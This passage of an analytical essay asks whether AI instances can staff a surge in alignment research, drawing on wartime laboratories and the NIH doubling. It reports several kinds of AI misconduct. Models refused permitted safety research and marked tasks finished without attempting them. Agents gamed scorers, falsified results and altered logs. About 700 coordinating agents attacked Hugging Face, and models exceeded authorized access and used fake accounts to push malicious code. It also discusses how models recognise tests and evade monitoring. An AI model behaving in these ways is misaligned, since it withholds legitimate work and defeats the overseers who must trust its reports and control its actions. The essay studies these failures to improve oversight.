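The medical surges show why this gap matters. OSRD could give its best malaria compounds to people and find out whether the animal tests had predicted the results. Cancer researchers relied for decades on a mouse test that predicted poorly, but they could compare its results with what happened to patients, and they eventually replaced it. In both programs, the cheap animal tests were useful because researchers occasionally checked them against more expensive tests in people.

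Researchers can do something similar in alignment as long as a mistake would be survivable. They can use easy-to-run tests to predict how a fairly weak model will behave, then release it under supervision and check the predictions. How much they learn about the next model depends on how different it is, and Griffin identifies the size of that difference as one of the main points of disagreement. Another reader of the note replies that AI progress has so far been rapid but continuous, and that models now arrive in smaller steps.

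If that remains true, each generation can serve as a partial check on the tests used for the previous one. It would stop being true if a model gained an important new ability, such as recognizing tests and behaving well only during them. A developer can guard against this by making predictions about each new model before studying it, and by treating a run of wrong predictions as a reason to delay building the next model.

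## Can human review keep up with output at machine speed?

When no quick test can settle a question, somebody has to read the research and decide whether to believe it. How carefully people can do this depends on the review ratio, which is the hours of competent checking available per unit of research. A laboratory with 100 hours of expert time and 50 new papers a week has two hours per paper. If a proper check takes two hours, the reviewers can just keep up, but with any more papers they have to skip some or rush.

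### Why review kept pace in human surges

In a human workforce, the people who produce research can also check it. Suppose *n* researchers each spend *h* hours a week reviewing other people's work and finish *q* reports a week. The review ratio is

*nh* / *nq* = *h* / *q*

so the size of the workforce cancels out. If everyone reviews for four hours a week and finishes one report every four weeks, there are 16 hours of checking for each report, whether the laboratory employs 20 people or 2,000.

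This assumes that newcomers can judge research as well as the people they join. Many can't at first, so the amount of competent review relative to research output drops while they learn. OSRD largely avoided the problem by recruiting trained scientists and using specialists as reviewers.

OSRD's own review ratio can only be estimated roughly. The agency signed more than 2,500 contracts in about six years, or around eight a week. Its tens of thousands of scientists produced just over 10,000 technical reports, less than one per scientist for the whole war. If 100 of the 850 full-time employees had each spent ten hours a week reading reports, together they could have spent about 30 hours on each report. The 100 readers and ten hours are guesses, and many of the 850 were probably administrators, but even a tenth of that reading time would have allowed three hours per report.

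### The arithmetic for AI instances

AI instances add to the pile of reports without adding human reviewers. If *A* instances each finish *p* reports a week, the ratio becomes

*nh* / (*nq* + *Ap*)

The laboratory of 20 people writes five reports a week and has 80 hours to review them, or 16 hours per report. Adding 100 AI instances that each finish one report a week would cut that to about 46 minutes. If all 20 people gave up their own research and reviewed full-time, they would have eight hours per report. Restoring the 16 hours would take 40 full-time reviewers, and another 100 instances would require another 40.

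Agents can propose methods faster than one person can check them. In Anthropic's August study, agents proposed 1,601 methods in at most 2,400 agent-hours, or about one every hour and a half. If each method took two hours to check, one person would need about 3,200 hours, or 80 working weeks, to check them all. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers, the checking would cost about $480,000, compared with less than $10,000 for the agents' model use.

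Chen and colleagues didn't have to review every method by hand, because a program scored them all. A person could check the ten winners in 20 hours, at two hours each. In research without a reliable score, reviewers have to read every paper to find out which ones are worthwhile.

Suppose a laboratory has 100 reviewer-hours a week and its output keeps doubling:

| Papers per week | Time per paper if reviewers read them all | Papers left unchecked if each check takes two hours | Share unchecked |
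|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 hours | 0 | 0% |
| 100 | 1 hour | 50 | 50% |
| 200 | 30 minutes | 150 | 75% |
| 400 | 15 minutes | 350 | 87.5% |

The two hours may also increase. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* predicts that more capable agents will design more elaborate experiments, which take longer to evaluate. It also warns that a method for aligning a superintelligence might rest on arguments that people can't follow at all, a problem that hiring more reviewers wouldn't solve.

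### What hurried reviewers miss

People who check a machine's work are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when they have evidence that it is wrong. In 2023, the radiologist Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but about 20 percent when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent.

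Reviewers who know that AI agents sometimes cheat might be more suspicious than the radiologists were. But they need time to follow up on their suspicions, and they have less of it as the review ratio falls.

Scientific peer review is already under this kind of pressure. Submissions to the AI conference NeurIPS rose from about 9,500 in 2020 to about 21,600 in 2025. The organizers recruited more than 20,000 reviewers for 2025, largely from the same community that writes the papers, so the number of reviewers per paper held up much as the formula predicts. It is less clear whether the quality of reviewing held up too. Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, estimated that 21 percent of the reviews for ICLR 2026, another leading AI conference, were entirely AI-generated.

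In January 2026, GPTZero, another detection company, reported more than 100 invented citations in about 50 papers that NeurIPS had accepted in 2025. Some authors may have added the citations after review. An invented citation doesn't make a paper's results wrong, but it is one of the easiest faults to check for.

Errors in an experiment's design are hard to see from the write-up alone. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other AI models. Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 percent of the runs couldn't return any answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Someone with 15 minutes to read the write-up would probably think the result was interesting. To find the mistake, they would have to look at the settings and the failed runs.

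The two best models in that evaluation met 65 percent of the requirements that Epoch sets for its employees. Hong and colleagues point out that Epoch would have rejected every piece of the two models' work or sent it back for revision. A person therefore still has to find and repair each fault, and the repairs also take up reviewers' time.

As models improve, though, some work needs less checking. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its evaluation because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. But people can judge a chart at a glance, and they may be slower to notice when a model's research has become good enough to trust.

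### When checking is easier than inventing

Reviewers don't have to repeat all the work they check. Wen and colleagues report that they spent far less time understanding and verifying their agents' solutions than they would have spent coming up with those solutions. They don't give hours, but it is plausible that checking was faster, since a good idea may come only after many failures and a reviewer can skip those.

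Suppose it takes a person 40 hours to devise and test a method, and four hours to check one. A full-time reviewer could then keep up with ten human researchers, but that capacity doesn't grow with the number of AI agents. If the agents produced as much as 100 researchers, the reviewer would leave 90 percent of their work unchecked.

The agents' solutions were also fairly easy to understand. They relied on familiar ideas, such as checking whether a model gives consistent answers. The complexity of their code rose early in the run, then leveled off while scores kept rising. The agents often tested which parts of a method contributed to its score, so they had already removed most of the useless ones.

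Cheating was harder to check for. On the coding problems, for instance, one agent learned to group programs by the AI model that wrote them and work out which groups were mostly correct. Researchers would normally test a suspicious method on data from a different source, but Wen and colleagues found that methods exploiting patterns in their math and coding data also did well on the separate test data. So reviewers couldn't rely on a second test and had to understand why a method worked.

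Wen and colleagues recommend testing agents' methods on entirely new datasets. They also expect solutions to become harder to verify if developers reward agents only for results, so they suggest training agents to make their work legible to people. Legible work would save reviewers time, but a clear and persuasive explanation can still be wrong.

### Ways to stretch the reviewers' time

One option is to check a random sample. If a share *e* of papers has a fault that reviewers would recognize, the chance that a sample of *k* papers contains at least one of them is

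1 − (1 − *e*)ᵏ

If one paper in a hundred is faulty, a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including a faulty one. Reviewing that sample takes 600 hours at two hours per paper, whether the laboratory has produced 10,000 papers or a million. Sampling is therefore the only form of human review that takes barely more time as output grows.

Sampling works especially well on errors shared by copies of the same AI. If the same bug affects a fifth of all papers, a random sample of 20 will almost certainly include it. But sampling is poor at finding rare errors. If reviewers find nothing wrong in a sample of 300 papers out of 10,000, 1 percent of the total, or 100 papers, could still be faulty. A safety assessment might depend on one of them. So it makes sense to check the most important papers in full and sample the rest.

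Sampling also can't reveal faults that reviewers fail to recognize, however large the sample. Training agents for human approval tends to leave these faults in their work.

Another option is to make agents register their methods before seeing results, as Chen and colleagues did in August. A reviewer can then reject a bad design before it uses up computing time, and an agent can't invent a justification afterward for a lucky result. But somebody or something still has to read every plan, and registration didn't stop some of the agents in August from resubmitting unchanged methods. An agent could also follow a registered plan exactly and still measure the wrong thing.

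A laboratory could save more time by condensing many papers into a few. If an agent combines 100 papers into one synthesis that takes 20 hours to check, reviewers avoid 180 hours of work. But the synthesis may repeat mistakes from the papers or leave out results that don't fit. A summary of GPT-6 Astra's pilot, for example, could have repeated the false finding without mentioning the answer limit. The agents that Owen and Bye studied overstated their results in their write-ups, so a summary of those write-ups would be based on overstated results.

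To guard against this, reviewers can pick claims from the synthesis at random and trace each back to the original data. AI research is well suited to such audits because agents can record every failed attempt, while human researchers rarely publish theirs. The records are too long for anyone to read in full, but a reviewer checking one claim needs only a small part of them.

Machine-checked proof is the most complete solution where it applies, because reviewers only have to read the theorem statement and its definitions. But few questions about how a trained model will behave can be stated as formal theorems.

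### AI reviewers

If AI instances could review research as well as experts do, a laboratory could add reviewers as easily as researchers, and the size of the workforce would again not affect whether review keeps up with output. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested part of this ability by having models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, based on questions that might motivate a research project. Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores. That researcher's preference counts as the correct answer.

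Claude Fable 5 chose correctly 60 percent of the time, while Baig and colleagues estimate that experienced researchers would manage 77 percent. Each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so even Fable 5 was only narrowly better than chance. Every other model was within the range expected from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. The test used too few pairs to rank the models reliably.

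Irrelevant details easily swayed the models' judgments. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also favored proposals that closely answered the motivating question, although they were instructed not to. On the 18 pairs where both proposals had the same motivating question, removing it improved accuracy by 17 points. On the other 74 pairs, Fable 5 was right 69 percent of the time. Baig and colleagues think future models could match the human researchers.

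Before discussion, the human researchers agreed with one another on only 53 percent of comparisons, counting judgments at every level of confidence. Chance alone would give about 50 percent. After discussion, agreement reached 68 percent on judgments made with strong confidence. The 77 percent figure applies to pairs chosen because one proposal seemed clearly better. It is also an estimate, and a more conventional measure gives 83 percent but covers only 50 of the pairs. Adding human reviewers may therefore help little on this kind of question unless they have time to talk to one another.

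A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that *TASTE* gave neither the researchers nor the models much of a chance. The researchers spent about ten minutes reading and discussing each proposal, and the models did little reasoning and couldn't search the web. The criticism is fair, and Fable 5 did improve from 48 to 60 percent when it could reason for longer. But it was the only model that consistently benefited from more reasoning, so extra computing time may not be enough. Ten minutes per proposal is also realistic for a reviewer with hundreds to read.

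AI reviewers may be particularly bad at judging their own work. In November, Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. Models also tend to favor other models that make similar mistakes, so using a different model as the reviewer may only partly help. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) cites earlier research in which models' preference for their own judgments persisted after researchers accounted for quality. Models may have this bias because their own style is familiar, in which case hiding the author's name wouldn't remove it.

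A laboratory would have to test models on reviewing itself, because general ability is a poor guide to which model to trust with it. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results, but when Hong graded their work by hand, Astra averaged 65 percent and Fable averaged 17 points higher.

AI systems do much better when they can run experiments and see a score. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate agent wrote all the code. The paper measured how much computing time each model needed to match the best human expert's score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the expert (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. This efficiency measure has doubled roughly every three months since December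 2025.

These results don't contradict *TASTE*, because the problems were already chosen and each had a score. But they suggest a better use for AI reviewers than asking for a verdict. A reviewer that is good at designing experiments could look for the test most likely to expose a weak claim, run it, and give the result to a person. The person would then have new evidence to judge alongside the paper. This wouldn't help with claims that no experiment can test.

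A laboratory can also choose to produce less. In the earlier example, 100 instances each finished one report a week, which left 20 full-time reviewers with eight hours per report. If each instance instead finished one report every four weeks, the reviewers would have 32 hours per report. The instances could use the extra time to repeat their experiments, look for bugs and write shorter explanations. They would still miss the errors they all share, but the reviewers would have more time to look for them.

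## Can AI instances be trusted as vetted staff were?

Reviewers can read a report faster if they have good reason to trust its author, because they need to look only for honest mistakes. Wartime laboratories had several reasons to trust their staff, and spies still got into the most secret of them. Most of those reasons don't apply to AI instances, but people can check AI instances in ways that wartime security officers couldn't check scientists.

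### Vetting in wartime

Physics was a small profession in 1940, so a laboratory director could usually find somebody who had taught or worked with a candidate. Security officers then looked into the candidate's past, including any political associations. Compartmentalization restricted most people to what their own jobs required, which limited the damage if the vetting missed something. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014) lists compartmentalization among the practices the Manhattan Project pioneered or refined for later secret programs.

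The staff also had their own reasons to be loyal. Anyone who passed on secrets risked prison, and a scientist who faked results risked a reputation that had taken years to build. Most of the staff wanted the Allies to win.

The Manhattan Project sometimes relaxed security to help the work. In July 1943, its head, General Leslie Groves, ordered security officers to clear J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, despite his communist associations, because Groves considered him essential. Los Alamos also held a weekly colloquium where scientists discussed one another's problems, which helped the research but weakened the limits on what each scientist knew.

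### The spies at Los Alamos

According to the official history quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, the project's counterintelligence agents handled more than 1,500 cases in which secret information reached unauthorized people, as well as about 100 cases of suspected espionage and 200 of suspected sabotage. Most of the leaks were harmless. *AHF: A Secrecy Sieve*, in the Los Alamos Daily Post, mentions a contractor in New York who left a classified file at a train station, and points out that the agents caught many such people while the real spies went unsuspected.

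At least four people spied at Los Alamos during the war. The historians Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes identified one of them, Oscar Seborer, only in 2019. The Los Alamos National Laboratory names the other three in its own history, and each of them exposed a different weakness in the vetting:

- Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, was already spying when he lived in Britain. He came with a British mission, and the Americans relied on British assurances about its members.
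- Theodore Hall was 19 and the project's youngest scientist, so he had little past to check.
- David Greenglass, a machinist, belonged to a spy ring led by his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. In his case, a personal network helped the other side.

The spies were punished late, if at all. Fuchs confessed in 1950 and was sentenced to 14 years. He then identified his courier, Harry Gold, from photographs, and Gold's confession led the FBI to Greenglass, as the Nuclear Museum recounts. Hall escaped punishment, and about fifty years passed before the public learned what he had done. Klehr and Haynes's *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy* describes another spy who escaped punishment, the chemist Clarence Hiskey, even though both the FBI and Army Intelligence had identified him as a Soviet spy.

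The stolen secrets helped the Soviet Union build atomic weapons sooner and more cheaply. But there is no evidence that Fuchs, Hall or Greenglass corrupted the American research. Fuchs worked on implosion, the design used at Nagasaki, and had good reason to do it well, because the Soviet Union needed a working design to copy.

Wartime vetting didn't stop a few people from leaking secrets, and the record doesn't show whether it would have stopped a scientist who wanted to falsify results. With AI, falsified results are at least as great a worry as leaks, because an AI instance that hid a dangerous model's faults could lead a company to release that model.

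### What an AI instance has instead

Each wartime reason for trust has a rough equivalent for AI instances:

| Wartime reason for trust | Closest equivalent for an AI instance | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Personal networks | The developer's experience with earlier models | A new model may differ from the old ones |
| Background checks | Records of how the developer trained the model | Nobody can reliably work out a model's aims from them |
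| Compartments | Sandboxes and limited permissions | Agents may find a way around them |
| Legal penalties | Retraining or withdrawing the model | A model that would resist retraining has a reason to hide its faults |
| Reputation | The past conduct of other copies | The instance has no career to lose |
| Shared aims | Alignment training | The model may learn only to appear well behaved |

Compartmentalization is probably the security measure that carries over best to AI instances. A laboratory can give an instance only the files it needs. The next session starts without memory of those files unless someone supplies it, whereas Klaus Fuchs still knew what he had learned at Los Alamos after he left.

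Of the safeguards used with vetted staff, legal penalties transfer least well to AI instances. Prison deters people because they will still be around to serve the sentence, but an instance may stop running as soon as its task is finished.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) relies on several of these equivalents to assess whether the company's models might have severe hidden misalignment, meaning aims or habits that conflict with what the developer intended. It concludes that misalignment of this kind affecting a model's behavior in general is very unlikely. Its evidence includes experience with earlier models (roughly a reference), the way Anthropic trained the current ones (roughly a background check) and direct tests of their behavior (roughly an interview). None is conclusive, and Anthropic judges such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely" based on its training methods alone.

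### Ten disloyal people or a thousand disloyal copies

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 workers, and each has a 1 percent chance of being disloyal. An AI instance counts as disloyal here if it deliberately works against the people in charge, whatever the cause.

If the workers are 1,000 people who choose independently, each with a 1% chance of being disloyal, about ten will be disloyal. The chance that all 1,000 are loyal is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, and the chance that more than 20 are disloyal is less than 1 in 500. The laboratory can be nearly certain that a few workers are disloyal and almost all the rest are loyal.

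Now suppose the 1,000 workers are copies of one model, and their loyalty depends only on their weights. There is a 99 percent chance that none is disloyal and a 1 percent chance that all are, so the average number of disloyal workers is still ten.

Suppose each worker has a 1 in 100 chance of being disloyal, and a second worker, picked at random, has to approve each result. If the workers are independent people, the chance that both the author and the checker are disloyal is 1 in 10,000, and requiring a third person reduces it to one in a million. Identical copies are either all loyal or all disloyal, so the chance stays at 1 in 100 however many of them have to approve.

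Copies are safer when a single leak would ruin a project, because a 1 percent chance of having any leakers is much better than a near certainty of having at least one. They are more dangerous when a project could survive ten bad workers but not a thousand. Research is usually closer to the second case, because loyal colleagues, if there are any, can repeat a suspicious experiment.

### Partly shared disloyalty

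In practice, copies of an AI model don't all behave alike, because each has its own task and context. Anthropic's *Risk Report* therefore distinguishes pervasive misalignment from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in certain situations.

If *p* is each worker's chance of being disloyal and *r* is the correlation between workers, the chance that two randomly chosen workers are both disloyal is

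*p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*)

This is the figure for independent people when *r* = 0 and for identical copies when *r* = 1. The table adds two cases in between. In every row, the average number of disloyal workers is ten.

| Workforce | Chance that any are disloyal | Number disloyal in that case | Chance that two random workers both are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent people | Nearly 100% | About 10 | 0.01% |
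| Copies with a 10% chance of a fault that appears in a tenth of contexts | 10% | About 100 | 0.1% |
| Copies with a 2% chance of a fault that appears in half of contexts | 2% | About 500 | 0.5% |
| Copies with a 1% chance of a fault that appears in every context | 1% | 1,000 | 1% |

In the second row, *r* is only about 0.09, but a second worker's check fails ten times as often as it does among independent people.

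Both middle rows also assume that the author and the checker work in unrelated contexts. If they read the same instructions and documents, whatever triggers the fault in one will probably trigger it in the other, and the chance that both are disloyal returns to 1 percent. A laboratory that uses copies to check one another should therefore vary what they see, for example by giving the checker the data and code without the author's explanation of why the work matters.

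Anthropic considers its safeguards likely to prevent a catastrophe from undiscovered context-dependent misalignment, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent one if the misalignment is pervasive.

### The OpenAI agents that worked together

Copies can also become disloyal together because they influence one another. In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on agents that it meant to keep isolated. METR (2026), an independent group that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 of the agents communicated through an unsanctioned message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

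Redwood Research investigated the incident with METR, and Greenblatt (2026) summarizes the findings for Redwood in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. One agent decided that it couldn't complete its task legitimately and started the message board. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had posted there. Agents most often joined the attack to learn how the test's scoring program worked, so that they could trick it. Some ended their own runs early to collect information for the others.

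One internal OpenAI model produced most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol produced roughly 5 percent. The participants were therefore mostly copies of one model, but they didn't all act alike. About 58 percent of the 1,200 agents joined the attack, and at least one agent called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an explainer based on METR's data, counts at least twenty agents that questioned whether to take part in the attack or other cheating, and three that considered warning people. METR found no evidence that any of them tried to.

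A conspiracy of 700 people would be hard to keep secret because any one of them could report it. Hundreds of AI copies provided no such protection here. The compartments also failed for many agents at once, because every agent that read about another agent's workaround could use it.

The 58 percent doesn't measure how often AI researchers would be disloyal. OpenAI was testing more than these 1,200 agents, the test itself called for hacking, and some of its tasks were impossible to complete as intended. Greenblatt also reports that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to fool an automatic scorer, and rarely to deceive people.

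The OpenAI agents were very unlike Fuchs in this respect. He was loyal to another country, something background checks look for. The agents had no other employer, and they did harm by pursuing their assigned task too hard. Anthropic found something similar after its own models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this to poor operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. An agent can have these faults without any hidden long-term aim, so a laboratory that screened only for divided loyalties would miss them.

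### Reading the records

METR and Redwood could read about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and they published their findings less than two months after the attack. Wartime investigators had no comparable record, and they learned about several of the atomic spies only after codebreakers decrypted Soviet messages, according to the Nuclear Museum.

But agents can tamper with records. More than 7 percent of the transcripts contained results agents had deliberately falsified, though the cases the investigators saw were tests that were easy to notice. Agents also altered some logs, but the investigators didn't see them succeed in changing the original records behind the transcripts.

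A search can also easily leave out relevant transcripts. Anthropic first looked through about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached real systems during cybersecurity tests, and it found three. While gathering material for METR, it noticed a set of transcripts it had overlooked, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

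An initial scan picked out 9.2 million of those transcripts, and Claude reviewed them. A person spending one minute on each and working 2,000 hours a year would have needed about 77 years. Developers therefore have to use AI to investigate AI, and the investigating model may be closely related to the one under investigation. METR and Redwood relied heavily on GPT-5.6 models, one of which had taken part in the incident. In one case, the AI's summary didn't make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The investigators saw no sign that the omission was intentional, but a workforce of copies could have an undetected fault that its AI investigators share.

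### Testing for sabotage

A laboratory can also test a model far more thoroughly than it can test a person. It can put an instance in a tempting situation, see what the instance does, and repeat the test on a copy with no memory of the first attempt. The results apply to some extent to every copy, whereas testing one scientist reveals little about another.

Suppose a disloyal model would misbehave in one test out of a hundred. It would have a 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent, chance of getting through 500 tests without misbehaving. If the laboratory initially thought there was a 1 percent chance that the model was disloyal, a clean record would reduce that to about 1 in 15,000.

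Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested whether models would sabotage safety research (Souly, Kirk et al., *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026). They studied GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models have since replaced all four.

In each test, the model acted as a research assistant inside an AI company, while a second AI model played the user and supplied the results of the assistant's actions. The researchers varied four features:

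- The purpose of the research, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself.
- The work itself, such as writing training data or summarizing experiments.
- Whether the research would change the assistant's own model or a different one.
- Whether the assistant worked alone or with a user.

Every task gave the assistant a way to do a deliberately poor job. An AI grader flagged a few possible cases of sabotage. People reviewed a sample of these and judged them all false alarms, mostly because the assistant had a reasonable justification for what it did. Souly and colleagues therefore found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models.

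They did find that Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help. For example, the models objected to research that would reduce a model's autonomy, or said that people should supervise changes to the models' training. Refusals depended mainly on the purpose of the research, and whether it would change the assistant's own model made no overall difference. When working alone, the two models often marked a task as finished without attempting it, though they sometimes did the work after a few automatic reminders.

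Sonnet 4.5 also refused to help with some of the institute's real work. In one case, it agreed to help after a researcher wrote a Q&A explaining why the research was important, but the early Opus 4.5 still refused.

An open refusal is much less dangerous than sabotage, because people know about it and can give the job to someone else. But if all the workers are copies of one model, there may be nobody else to give it to. The refusals also concerned research that a safety laboratory particularly needs, such as work on self-preservation.

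### When models recognize tests

A clean record is much weaker evidence of loyalty if the model can tell when it is being tested. Suppose the disloyal model in the earlier example recognizes 90 percent of tests and behaves well in those. It will misbehave in only one test out of a thousand, so passing 500 tests lowers the probability that the model is disloyal only from 1 percent to 0.6 percent. If it recognizes every test, the probability stays at 1 percent however many it passes.

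Souly and colleagues tried to make their tests realistic by imitating the tools and working environment of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They showed models pairs of records, one from a simulation and one from the institute's own use of Claude Code. On ordinary tasks, the models could barely tell them apart, and the best model was right 62 percent of the time.

The models were much better at picking out the sabotage tests. They often based their answers on how sensitive and high-stakes the situation was. Better simulation can't fully solve this, because a model can reasonably suspect a test when it gets a task that companies seldom give to AI. If companies start giving AI such tasks routinely, the tests should become harder to spot.

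Models also sometimes raised the possibility of a test unprompted. The early Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7 percent of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1 percent with it, compared with 26.5 and 36.3 percent for Sonnet 4.5. These figures don't show how often awareness changed the models' behavior, since a model might mention a test and still act as if the situation were real, or suspect a test without mentioning it. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers couldn't see its reasoning.

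This makes improvements hard to interpret. In a separate AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the reason was better training or awareness of the test. METR had raised the same problem in its March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, where its main disagreement with Anthropic was that test awareness might weaken the company's evidence that the model was well aligned.

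Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that it is hard to tell whether a company's training has only taught its models to do well on alignment tests. A model could learn this without planning to deceive anyone, as a student can learn to pass an exam without understanding the subject.

Studying a model's internals may help, because researchers can look for activity that goes with recognizing a test, suppress it, and see whether the model behaves differently. Anthropic did this with Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and the model misbehaved somewhat more often. No security officer could do this to a person. But researchers can't yet read a model's aims directly from its weights, and suppressing one kind of activity may leave the model other ways to recognize a test.

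### Trust that depends on limited ability

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's August conclusions in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

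METR's reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions.

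Wartime laboratories recruited the ablest scientists they could find and based their trust on what they knew about the scientists' lives. For now, developers can reasonably trust a model because its abilities are limited, but automating alignment research requires very capable models. A model that can design an experiment to reveal a subtle fault can probably also design one that conceals it. As models get better at research, developers will need stronger evidence about what the models are trying to do. Cotra points out that there is still no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control.

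## What limits a surge once researchers are no longer scarce?

A laboratory that trusts its AI researchers can run as many of them as its processors allow. Its research may still not go much faster, because research also needs experiments, equipment and people to judge the results. When one of these is scarce, adding more of the others helps little. The US government learned something similar when it suddenly gave biomedical scientists far more money.

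### The doubling of the NIH budget

The yearly budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of biomedical research, rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, put the real increase at 66 percent, after adjusting for the rising cost of biomedical research. Growth then nearly stopped, and by 2007 inflation had cut the budget's real value by almost 11 percent from its 2004 level.

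There is little evidence that the extra money produced more knowledge, though most scientists thought it had. American laboratories published more biomedical papers each year, but the growth was not clearly faster than before the doubling. In *Be Careful What You Wish For*, a shorter article in Issues in Science and Technology, the two economists conclude that the doubling produced no dramatic increase in high-quality research. They grant that nobody knows what would have happened without it.

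The money quickly increased the number of postdocs, who have doctorates but work in someone else's laboratory, but barely changed the number of principal investigators, who run the laboratories. When growth stopped, the postdocs were competing for too few jobs. The imbalance began before the doubling. In the 1970s, about three-quarters of postdocs found academic jobs, but by the 2000s no more than 20 to 30 percent could expect an academic research position.

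Established scientists also had trouble winning grants. Between 2003 and 2006, applications for NIH's main grant for individual researchers rose by 18 percent and awards fell by 19 percent, so the success rate dropped from 30 to 21 percent. Scientists who feared losing their laboratories wrote more proposals, which left them less time to review their colleagues'.

Freeman and Van Reenen don't blame the doubling for every problem with scientific careers. The average age of scientists winning this grant for the first time rose from 35.2 in 1970 to 42.9 in 2005, which they attribute to a longer trend. But they criticize NIH for not using the extra money to improve young scientists' prospects.

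### Which effects depended on human careers

To explain the damage, the economists borrow a formula for investment in machinery:

*K*ₜ = *I*ₜ + (1 − *δ*)*K*ₜ₋₁

Here *K* is the number of scientists doing research, *I* is the number who join in a given year, and *δ* is the share who leave each year. Suppose a field has 10,000 scientists and 5 percent leave each year, so it needs 500 newcomers a year to stay the same size. To grow by 1,000 a year until it reaches 15,000, it has to take in 1,500 newcomers in the first year and 1,700 in the fifth. Once it stops growing, it needs only 750 a year. More than half of its yearly openings disappear at once, even though the field is larger than before, and people who began training during the boom are still in training.

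AI instances don't have this problem, because an operator can stop 900 of them when a project ends and start them again later. But the people a laboratory hires to supervise its instances could end up in the same position as the postdocs.

Freeman and Van Reenen also argue that fast growth is wasteful, because opening five laboratories at once is probably more than five times as disruptive as opening one. If disruption rises with the square of the number opened in a year, opening five at once causes 25 units of disruption, while opening one a year for five years causes only five. By contrast, the thousandth instance of an AI researcher costs about as much to start as the tenth if processors are available, though building data centers in a hurry may well cost extra.

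If few trained scientists are available at short notice, extra funding may raise their pay instead of the amount of research. A rush to run more AI instances could likewise raise the price of processors, the scarce input in that case.

Scientists submitted so many proposals partly because they needed grants to keep their laboratories open. But some of Anthropic's agents, which didn't face that pressure, resubmitted unchanged methods in case they scored higher by chance. An AI laboratory that lets its instances request experiments should therefore expect more requests than it can grant, especially if it rewards them for getting results.

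### Amdahl's law

In 1967, the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors speeds up only the parts of a program that can run in parallel. The same arithmetic applies to any project in which some of the work can't go faster:

speed-up = 1 / [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*]

Here *p* is the share of the original time that can be shortened, and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI can speed up everything except 20 days of experiments. If the other 80 days of work go ten times faster, they take eight days and the project takes 28, a speed-up of about 3.6. If that work goes a hundred times faster, the speed-up is 4.8. Even if it takes no time, the experiments still take 20 days, so the project can't go more than five times faster.

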